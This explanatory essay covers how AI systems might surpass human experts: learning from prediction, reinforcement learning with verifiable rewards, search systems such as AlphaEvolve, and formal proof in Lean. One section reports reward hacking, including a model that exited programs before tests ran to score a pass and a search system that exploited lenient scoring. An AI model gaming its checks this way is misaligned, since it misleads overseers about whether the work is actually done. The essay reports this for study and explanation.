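In all these experiments, the training data consisted of people's choices and beliefs. A lot of writing also records things the writer observed but couldn't have predicted. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but never found the laws behind their motion. Johannes Kepler later used Brahe's records to show that planets move in ellipses, and Kepler's work helped lead Isaac Newton to his theory of gravity.

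A model could be trained on texts written up to 1601, including Brahe's journal. Each time the journal gave a position for Mars, training would push the model to predict it more accurately. Brahe only had to look at the sky and write down what he saw, but the model would have to work out how Mars moves to predict the entry. Training would therefore reward the model for understanding something that Brahe did not.

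*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives a mathematical example of text that is harder to predict than to write. Some web page probably lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote "8,051, 83, 97" only had to multiply, but a model predicting what follows 8,051 has to factor it. The results section of a scientific paper is similar, because the scientists ran the experiment and the model has to predict the outcome.

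The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because it compares the model with experts doing the same task, whereas Brahe recorded positions and the model predicts them. People collecting data therefore have a reason to keep raw measurements, laboratory notebooks and the results of failed experiments, as well as the conclusions experts drew from them.

But a model won't necessarily find an insight just because its training target rewards it. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that knowing the best possible performance on a task doesn't help much in predicting what a particular system will achieve. Researchers have been able to check whether a model finds the insight in the case of planets.

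Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems outside its training data. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One contained the cosine of the cosine of a mass and ignored distance.

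*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the problem to how the model represented positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided space into thousands of numbered bins, and the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates and added some noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. When their model was given 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, as in Kepler's account, but when it was given only two, it encoded Newton's forces instead.

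The ellipse version also made more accurate long-range predictions. Training for prediction alone therefore did not favor Newton's forces over Kepler's ellipses, and the researchers got the forces by imposing a restriction they knew would suit Newton's theory. Both simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so each orbit was an exact ellipse. Real planets deviate slightly from their ellipses, and precise enough data might have rewarded a model for learning about gravity. Even so, a model that derives Kepler's ellipses from Brahe's observations has surpassed Brahe.

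A closer copy of the thought experiment would use a language model trained only on old text. Several now exist, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures how well they predict text written after their cutoff dates. In its tests, a model with a 1913 cutoff had 30% higher prediction error on later text than on earlier text. That increase reflects new words, names and events as well as new science, so we can't use it to judge whether the model could have anticipated any discovery.

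### Getting the prediction out

Even if a model has learned to predict the planets' positions better than any astronomer, it may still answer a user's question as an astronomer would. Cunningham compares two prompts. The first asks where Venus will be on 16 June, and a model that predicts human text should continue with what a person would say. The second begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", and the most likely continuation is Venus's actual position. The model could answer the first prompt less accurately than the second, so its developers also have to get it to use what it has learned.

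In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by measuring how predictable text was to the models instead of asking them questions. They took 200 summaries of recent neuroscience papers and made a second version of each with a substantially different result. They counted the version that was more predictable to a model as its choice. Fifteen models averaged 81% correct. The 171 human participants, mostly neuroscience researchers and doctoral students, averaged 63%, or 66% on the items where they rated their own expertise highest. Models trained only to predict text did better than versions of the same models further trained for conversation. Luo and colleagues suspect that conversational training makes models worse at this kind of inference, which fits Cunningham's argument.

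This is good evidence that models can learn something from the scientific literature that individual experts don't. But the models were compared with individuals, not with experts pooled together, and choosing between two results is much easier than predicting one. The models also tended to find the same items difficult (a correlation of 0.75), and these had little in common with the items humans found difficult (0.15). Combining votes from models and people would therefore probably help more than combining votes from models alone.

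Direct questions have given weaker results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) asked models which of two research ideas would work better in tests. The leading models of the time did no better than guessing, even with a system that retrieved relevant papers. The paper attributes this to poor elicitation, but the models may have lacked the knowledge. *SciPredict* (2026) asked for the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. Models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%. The experts could tell which of their predictions to trust, as their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were.

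*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models, giving them web access, scientific software and up to eight hours per task. The models had to rank chemical reactions, materials or proteins by a result measured in the laboratory. On a scale where random rankings average 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1, the best system scored 0.478 on the public tasks. Twelve of the thirteen systems also did significantly better than chance on 16 further tasks from unpublished experiments, whose results they couldn't have read anywhere.

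More computing didn't measurably improve GPT-6 Astra's results, though it took almost five times as long at its highest effort setting as at medium. The systems' rankings also agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), partly because the systems relied on the same simple assumptions about which factors push a result up or down. Polling more of these systems would remove little of the error, as with experts who share a misconception.

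### Combining fields

Even if a model can't predict an experiment's result better than a specialist, it has been trained on the work of specialists in many fields and might make connections that would require one person to know all of them. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on scientific questions, and they averaged 38.6% on questions within one discipline and 32.0% on questions that spanned several. Some of the difference may arise because the questions that spanned several disciplines were harder in other ways. The scores also don't show whether models do better than people on those questions, because a chemist working alone might score well below 32% on questions that also require biology.

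Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, looked for combinations of ideas that make sense together but that no existing group of researchers is likely to think of. They extracted 273 recurring ideas from about 16,000 papers on language models. They then trained one small model to score whether a set of ideas could plausibly appear in the same paper, and another to score whether any existing group of researchers had the background to propose it. Their search favours sets that score high on the first model and low on the second.

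Ordinary prompting produced ideas close to familiar ones. In 300 separate requests for new combinations of three ideas, Claude Opus 4.7 repeated itself so much that its answers had the variety of about 57 distinct combinations. The search's 300 combinations had the variety of about 225 distinct ones. Ten human raters gave proposals from the two methods the same average quality score, but they rated only ten from each.

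For a stricter test, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the system from pre-2025 papers alone and used it to rank 1.14 million combinations. Ranking by plausibility alone put 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers in the top 10,000, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. Nearly all of those 762 had already appeared in earlier papers. Of the 1,411 combinations that first appeared in 2025, the best setting found 40, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

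That is a real but modest ability to anticipate new research, and the system can only rearrange ideas already in the literature. The test also counts only combinations that researchers came up with within a year. The reason for building such a system is to find combinations that nobody would have proposed, and someone would have to do the research to find out whether those are any good.

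## What changes when a program can check the answer?

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an attempt within seconds, whereas testing a new idea in most sciences takes months of research. A developer can therefore let a model try a problem thousands of times and train it on the attempts that pass. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### One step of training

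The checker is often just an answer key or a set of tests, though *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists compilers and proof checkers. An attempt usually gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward.
3. The training procedure compares each reward with the group's average.
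4. It adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

In group relative policy optimization, the size of the push on attempt i, called its advantage, is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ,

where r_i is the attempt's reward, μ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets a push of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

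A correct attempt gets a stronger push when fewer attempts succeed. If only one attempt out of eight is correct, it gets +2.65, but if seven are correct, each gets only +0.38. The checker tests only the result, so every step in an attempt gets the same push, including any that were useless or wrong.

### When every attempt fails

When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this a zero-advantage group in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and point out that it happens on exactly the problems the model most needs to learn from.

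If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts fails completely with probability (1 − p)^G:

| Chance of success per attempt | All 8 attempts fail | All 512 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | almost never |
| 1% | 92% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 60% |
| 0.001% | 99.99% | 99.5% |

Larger groups of attempts let a model learn from harder problems, but the computation required grows quickly. This is the main obstacle to using RLVR to surpass the best experts, because a model will probably fail every attempt at a problem that none of them could solve.

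A hint can sometimes help a model solve problems it otherwise never solves. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 98 mathematics problems that a model never solved and extracted a "reasoning blueprint" from each known solution, listing the essential steps and how they fit together. The model's prompt then included a simpler subproblem that required an ability from the blueprint. With this help, the model solved 78 of the original problems at least once, and 46.9% of its attempts were correct. Unless the subproblems revealed too much of the solutions, the model was already close to being able to solve many of these problems. But a blueprint can only be made if somebody has already solved the original problem.

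### Which tasks suit this kind of training

Wei proposes a "verifier's law", according to which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He gives five conditions:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the checker at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
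- The check can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them.

Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions. His main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, and nearly all popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions. But he acknowledges that a benchmark that didn't meet them would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison, so AI's success on them supports the law less strongly than it seems to.

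The conditions also cover only the checking. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), adds that the model must be able to start over and make many attempts. Making many attempts gets harder as problems get longer. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a 2025 interview, one of the researchers estimated that a research problem takes a mathematician about 1,500 hours, compared with an hour and a half for an olympiad problem. If a model also needed 1,500 hours per attempt, a one-second checker would hardly speed up training.

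### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known public demonstration came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. OpenAI had already used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but had published little about how. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1 as the first model anyone could download that matched or surpassed o1.

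DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero, which applied reinforcement learning without any demonstrations to a base model, one that had only learned to predict text. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the model had used the required format. DeepSeek reported that the share of correct attempts on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

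R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so DeepSeek started R1's training with a few thousand worked examples and added further rounds of both kinds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on the same test, compared with 79.2% for o1.

Newer models have far surpassed these scores. In July 2025, an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write proofs. Three former medalists graded each of its proofs. The researchers told Sequoia Capital that earlier work had focused on verifiable rewards, and that they became excited about their method when it improved results on tasks that are hard to verify. One of them thought the Millennium Prize problems were "still very far away", but OpenAI's system settled one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, little more than a year later. R1 is still worth studying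 because DeepSeek published its method.

### More reliable, or more able?

R1-Zero's improvement could mean that the model learned to solve new problems, or that it became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

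pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%. In practice, researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two correct attempts out of ten, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

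Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. For example, if a model solves each of 100 problems on 2% of attempts, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is over 99%. Training that makes it solve 60 of the problems every time and the other 40 never would change both figures to 60%.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 2,000 competition-style problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones:

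| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new ones, while pass@256 fell on both.

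The pattern was similar for other models and for programming and visual problems. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, so it could plausibly have written them itself. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ways of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k.

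According to *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026), Karan and Du got base models to approach or outperform trained ones on several tests by changing only how they sampled answers.

Lucky guesses complicate the comparison. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems from a school-level set and five of the six from the AIME. The AIME result is reassuring, but the sample is very small. The programming results are stronger evidence, since a guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

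A fall in pass@256 matters more when the user can recognise a correct attempt. Without a checker, a model that is right 28% of the time is clearly better than one right 10% of the time. But when a program can check attempts at an open problem, one success in thousands is enough, so the base model's wider coverage could be more useful.

### Evidence for new abilities

Theory doesn't settle the dispute. Yang and colleagues cite a result that standard training of this kind can't produce outputs that the base model gave zero probability. This rules out very little, because a language model normally gives every possible text a probability above zero. If a base model would find a solution once in a trillion attempts, it makes little sense to say it already had the ability.

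Researchers at NVIDIA responded to the sceptics by training models for much longer, using a method called ProRL. These models solved some tasks that the base model failed even with many attempts. Yang and colleagues note that the models improved on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar tasks, while performance on other tasks plateaued.

A follow-up paper, *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), started from a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. Another 134 hours of the same training, with 16 attempts per problem, raised its average mathematics score from 61.7 to 62.0. Training with 512 attempts per problem instead raised the score to 62.9 in 123 hours and 63.0 in 174 hours, so the plateau came partly from making too few attempts. But the gains were small, and on a few benchmarks neither method helped consistently. The researchers suspect that even 512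 attempts may be too few for some harder problems.

Other experiments test whether a model can learn to combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model functions that transform strings of text, then trained it on combinations of them with reinforcement learning. The model could then handle combinations it had never seen, including longer ones than any in its training. The skill also carried over to a different task where the model knew only the separate steps. Training it to predict the same data word by word had none of these effects.

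*OMEGA* (2025) reported that after reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills, models often scored over 69% on each skill but usually failed when a problem required two together. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy.

The difference probably comes from the training data, since Yuan and colleagues rewarded combinations of skills and *OMEGA* left them out. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills wasn't always enough for the combined tasks.

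The difficulty of the problems matters too. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of that length. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on longer problems by as much as 42 points. Problems far beyond the model's range didn't produce these gains. This could explain Yue and colleagues' results, because they tested ordinary mathematics and programming, which base models have already seen a lot of.

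*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers could inspect every step. Their model first learned rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce long strings to a single letter, within a length limit too tight to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. Even with 1,024 attempts, the base model solved only 17.5% of the test problems, and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved even hard problems within 16 attempts.

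The trained model had started combining rules into shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step. None of these shortcuts had appeared in its earlier training. The researchers got a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. This is good evidence that RLVR can create a new procedure. But each valid shortcut followed from rules the model already knew, and the problems were hard only because of the length limit.

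Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, saw no new strategies emerge from reinforcement learning. They taught models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both, then used reinforcement learning on longer puzzles. Models that knew both methods learned which one suited each puzzle and reached at least 95%. Those that knew only one levelled off at about 60% or 50% and didn't discover the other.

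Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found that training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems alone enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't before, but it eventually began to forget how to solve easier ones. Overall pass@k can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve some new problems.

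Cai and colleagues raised the average as well. In each of three rounds, they found the edge of a model's ability, trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems near that edge, and then used reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average across five models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. This method requires very few solutions, but developers of frontier models have no stronger model to write them.

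Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and outsiders can't repeat them on the leading models. Still, the results are reasonably consistent. RLVR seems able to add abilities when a model already has the necessary skills and occasionally combines them successfully. There is little evidence that it can teach a model a skill it lacks completely.

Reliability and ability are also hard to separate on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error about 0.6% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so about 90% of the time. A model can therefore become able to complete a long proof by getting more reliable at steps it could already do.

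### Searching for a better score

RLVR often relies on known answers. To get a result that nobody has supplied, a developer needs a problem whose solutions a program can check without a reference answer, such as the unsolved problems in FrontierMath. Kim's *rethinking verifiability* gives the example of a programming task that comes with its own tests.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for solutions to such problems through what Wei calls a very clever form of guess-and-check. A language model proposes changes to a program, and a separate evaluator runs the program and scores the result. The best programs go into a pool, and the model sees some of them when it makes its next proposals, but the model's weights never change.

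One example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. Anyone can check a proposed arrangement with some geometry. The smallest known hexagon had sides of 3.943, and AlphaEvolve found one with sides of 3.931. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 required.

A numerical score also helps when every attempt in a group fails. Suppose four attempts produce hexagons with sides of 4.00, 3.98, 3.97 and 3.95. None beats the record of 3.943, so a checker that rewarded only new records would give them all 0. If smaller hexagons earn higher rewards, the last attempt gets a push of about +1.39 and the first gets about −1.39. AlphaEvolve uses its scores to choose programs for the pool, but those scores also show which failures came closest.

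Learning to solve only one problem would normally count as overfitting, but Wei points out that this doesn't matter when the problem is unsolved and valuable, because one solution is enough.

TTT-Discover, a successor from January 2026, also trains the model during the search. It applies reinforcement learning to a single problem and favours the best solution over good average performance. Using an open model, it set records on the mathematician Paul Erdős's problem about overlapping sets of numbers and in writing fast code for graphics chips. Developers could also use such solutions, which no person wrote, as demonstrations for training later models.

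This kind of search needs a score that improves gradually as solutions get better, and many important questions don't have one. A proof with one false step may be nearly correct or beyond repair, and counting the correct steps doesn't reveal which. A record also doesn't prove that nothing better exists. AlphaEvolve's arrangement shows that eleven unit hexagons fit inside a larger hexagon with sides of 3.931, but a smaller outer hexagon may still be possible.

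### When the check rewards the wrong thing

A program that passes its tests may still not do its job. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at OpenAI that learned to exit a program before all the tests had run, which the training system counted as a pass. Earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the checker is called reward hacking.

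The formula for the advantage suggests that the danger is greatest on hard problems. If seven honest attempts fail and one attempt tricks the tests, the dishonest attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. On an easy problem where six honest attempts succeed and one fails, the dishonest attempt gets only +0.38, the same as each honest success. If all seven honest attempts succeed, its advantage is zero. Developers who give a model harder problems therefore need better tests.

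Search systems exploit flaws too. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it would exploit any leniency in the scoring, such as too much tolerance for rounding errors. Developers can fix this kind of flaw with exact arithmetic, but only if they notice it.

Even when the final answer is correct, the reasoning may be wrong. Abdulsalam and colleagues show how comparing attempts limits this. Suppose n of G attempts are correct, and a certain step appears in k⁺ of the correct attempts and k⁻ of the wrong ones. The total push on attempts containing that step is proportional to

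k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

If an invalid step appears in one of two correct attempts and five of six wrong ones, the difference in shares is 1/2 − 5/6 ≈ −0.33, so training discourages the step. Imitating the correct attempts would have taught the model to use it. In one experiment, a model trained by imitation did keep many more invalid steps. But comparing correct and wrong attempts can't remove a bad step that often leads to the right answer.

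Checking the steps as well as the answer would help. Zhang and colleagues found that this reduced reward hacking and improved accuracy, but they generated their problems by computer and knew the correct value at every step. Ordinary mathematical writing doesn't come with those values.

Training a model to solve problems doesn't necessarily make it better at recognising correct solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to solve problems, then asked them to judge another model's solutions. The smallest was right 46% of the time both before and after training, the middle one got worse, and the largest got better. When the researchers instead rewarded the smallest model only for correctly judging its own solutions, its accuracy as a judge rose to 62%. It also became slightly better at solving problems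 than the version trained to solve them.

Training can raise a model's score even when the rewards don't favor correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points, rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4.

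Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. The researchers attribute the effect to the training method's limit on how far each update can change a probability, which they say happens to favour whatever the model already does often. This model often reasoned by writing computer code, even though it couldn't run the code, and its answers were more accurate when they included it. Code appeared in about 65% of its answers before training and over 90% afterwards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues likewise describe the effect as amplifying habits from earlier training.

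Models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, mostly didn't improve with meaningless rewards. Many studies of RLVR, including several of those above, used Qwen models. A higher score after training therefore isn't enough to show that a model learned from the checker. Researchers also need to train a copy with random rewards and repeat the experiment on another family of models.

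## How does formal proof replace the expert referee?

An answer key tests only the final answer, but research mathematics usually requires a proof, and a faulty argument can reach a true conclusion. Journals send proofs to expert referees, who can take months or even years to check a hard one. With formal proof, a program does the referee's job. The author writes the proof in a language such as Lean, which makes every step explicit, and the program checks the steps one by one.

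### What Lean checks

Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant, and as the most popular of its kind among mathematicians. Here is a theorem with a three-line proof:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

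The top line states the theorem that if a and b are even natural numbers, then a + b is even. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines an even number as one that equals r + r for some r. The proof takes a number m with a = m + m and a number n with b = n + n. To show that a + b is even, it uses m + n as r, and a built-in procedure called omega does the arithmetic. If the last line used m + n + 1 instead, the arithmetic would fail and Lean would reject the proof.

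Lean expands these short commands into a longer proof made only of basic logical steps, then passes it to a component called the kernel. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, stress that the kernel is small and is the part people have to trust. Nobody has to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof. An author can still leave a gap by writing "sorry", or add an assumption (an axiom), but a simple command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and any gap appears in that list. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms.

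For training, the reward can be 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. In the earlier example of one correct proof and three subtly flawed ones, human raters gave all four the same mark. With this reward, the correct proof gets a push of about +1.7 and each flawed one gets about −0.6, however smoothly it reads. The developer needs a formal statement of the problem, but not an answer key, a known proof or an expert. In principle, even an unsolved problem can be used for training.

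Lean can also confirm intermediate results. If a model breaks a theorem into ten smaller claims and proves eight, those eight proofs are correct even if the other two claims are never proved, which makes it easier to divide up the work. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can check every result personally. In it, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says mathematicians value being able to work with people they have never met. Because Lean checks each proof, thousands of AI agents can work together in the same way.

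### Why there was so little to learn from

Until very recently, people had written very little formal mathematics. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) calls writing it "excruciatingly tedious". A mathematician writing a paper can say that a case is similar to the previous one, or that an estimate is standard, and leave the reader to fill in the details. Someone writing the proof in Lean has to fill them in, often after formalizing the definitions and background results that the paper assumes.

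Mathlib, written by a large community of volunteers, contains over a million lines, according to the Lean website. At about ten words per line, that is roughly ten million words, while large language models learn from trillions. Much of Mathlib also covers established mathematics, so a model that only imitated it would learn to write textbook results in Lean.

The first systems to prove theorems in Lean with language models had modest abilities. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes one that solved a variety of school competition problems, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. To train much stronger systems, developers needed many more formal problems, but not necessarily many more formal proofs.

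### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the best-known demonstration of formal proof replacing the expert referee. It attempted the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the full account appeared in Nature in November 2025, according to the timeline on the Lean website.

DeepMind trained a network of about 3 billion parameters on code and mathematical writing, then had it imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. After that, the network learned mainly from proofs it found itself.

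The problems came from autoformalization, the machine translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal one. A language model turned about a million problems into roughly 80 million Lean statements, often translating the same problem in several ways. Many of the translations were wrong, but they did less harm than a wrong answer key, which teaches a model to give wrong answers. A proof that the kernel accepts is a correct proof of the statement as written, even if that statement mistranslates the original problem. AlphaProof could also try to disprove statements, so even false ones could provide useful practice.

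AlphaProof searched for a proof by trying possible steps. After each step, Lean showed what remained to be proved. The network used this to suggest next steps and estimate how far each was from a complete proof, and Lean immediately rejected invalid steps. When a step split the problem into several parts, as a proof by cases does, AlphaProof had to prove all of them, so it rated the step by its hardest part.

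Each successful proof or disproof became training data, which made the network better at suggesting steps, so it could solve harder problems in the next round. This is the same cycle as in reinforcement learning with an answer key, except that the problems came without answers.

The cycle stops when a problem is so hard that every attempt fails. For such problems, AlphaProof generated a huge number of variants and trained on those, a method DeepMind calls test-time reinforcement learning. If the target is an inequality for all positive numbers, a variant might restrict it to whole numbers, weaken the bound, or assume two of the numbers are equal. The network solves some of these, learns from the proofs, and moves on to variants closer to the target. Unlike the blueprints in *MagicBeanStalk*, the variants don't require a known solution.

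At the olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition, which only five of the 609 contestants had fully solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system that solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 points out of 42, which is silver-medal level and one point short of gold. However, people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have four and a half hours for three problems. It also failed on both problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

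Newer systems have far surpassed it. According to Lean's timeline, AxiomProver, from the startup Axiom Math, solved 8 of the 12 Putnam problems during the competition. By September 2026 it led Lean's public ranking of AI systems on hard formalization problems, with 264 solved.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, reported that an early version of GPT-6 Astra had solved ten open problems. The tokens (word fragments that a model reads and writes) used to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in total at the price of an existing OpenAI model. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. AlphaProof could search only within Lean, while newer models can work out a proof in ordinary language first.

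Autoformalization has improved just as quickly. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, was the last theorem left to formalize on a well-known list of 100. Xena's *FLT* (2026), on the blog of Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard, announced that an internal Anthropic model had formalized it. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reported that the work took dozens of Claude agents eleven days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof used 29,500. Buzzard had led a community project to formalize the same theorem since 2024, funded by a five-year grant.

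### Navier–Stokes

The Fermat project formalized a proof that mathematicians already accepted, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, announced four days later, was new. It shows that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI says that about 10,000 agents worked at once to solve the problem. Nearly 100 agents had earlier solved the related problem for the Euler equations in about 50 hours.

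The Navier–Stokes solution arrived about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then, the agents working on the problem had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens, or about 100 billion words. A person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would take more than 700 years to read that much. Nobody needed to read this text, because only the final proof had to be checked.

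GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version of the proof. OpenAI describes the model that found the proof as significantly more capable than Astra, so the weaker model could formalize an argument it might not have been able to find. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result on the day it was announced.

OpenAI has revealed little about what it trained the stronger model on. Its announcement mentions the possible use of de-identified data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's sessions, but doesn't describe the other training data or mention whether formal proofs served as rewards. During the work, the model's agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

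### The October release

A month later, OpenAI published hundreds of results at once. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the results covered 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI therefore reported progress on about 9% of them.

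The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that broke an argument in one of them. The other two depended on the same construction. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard notes that none of the three came with Lean code, although around 45% of the manuscripts did. A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but a Lean proof that depended on it would normally fail.

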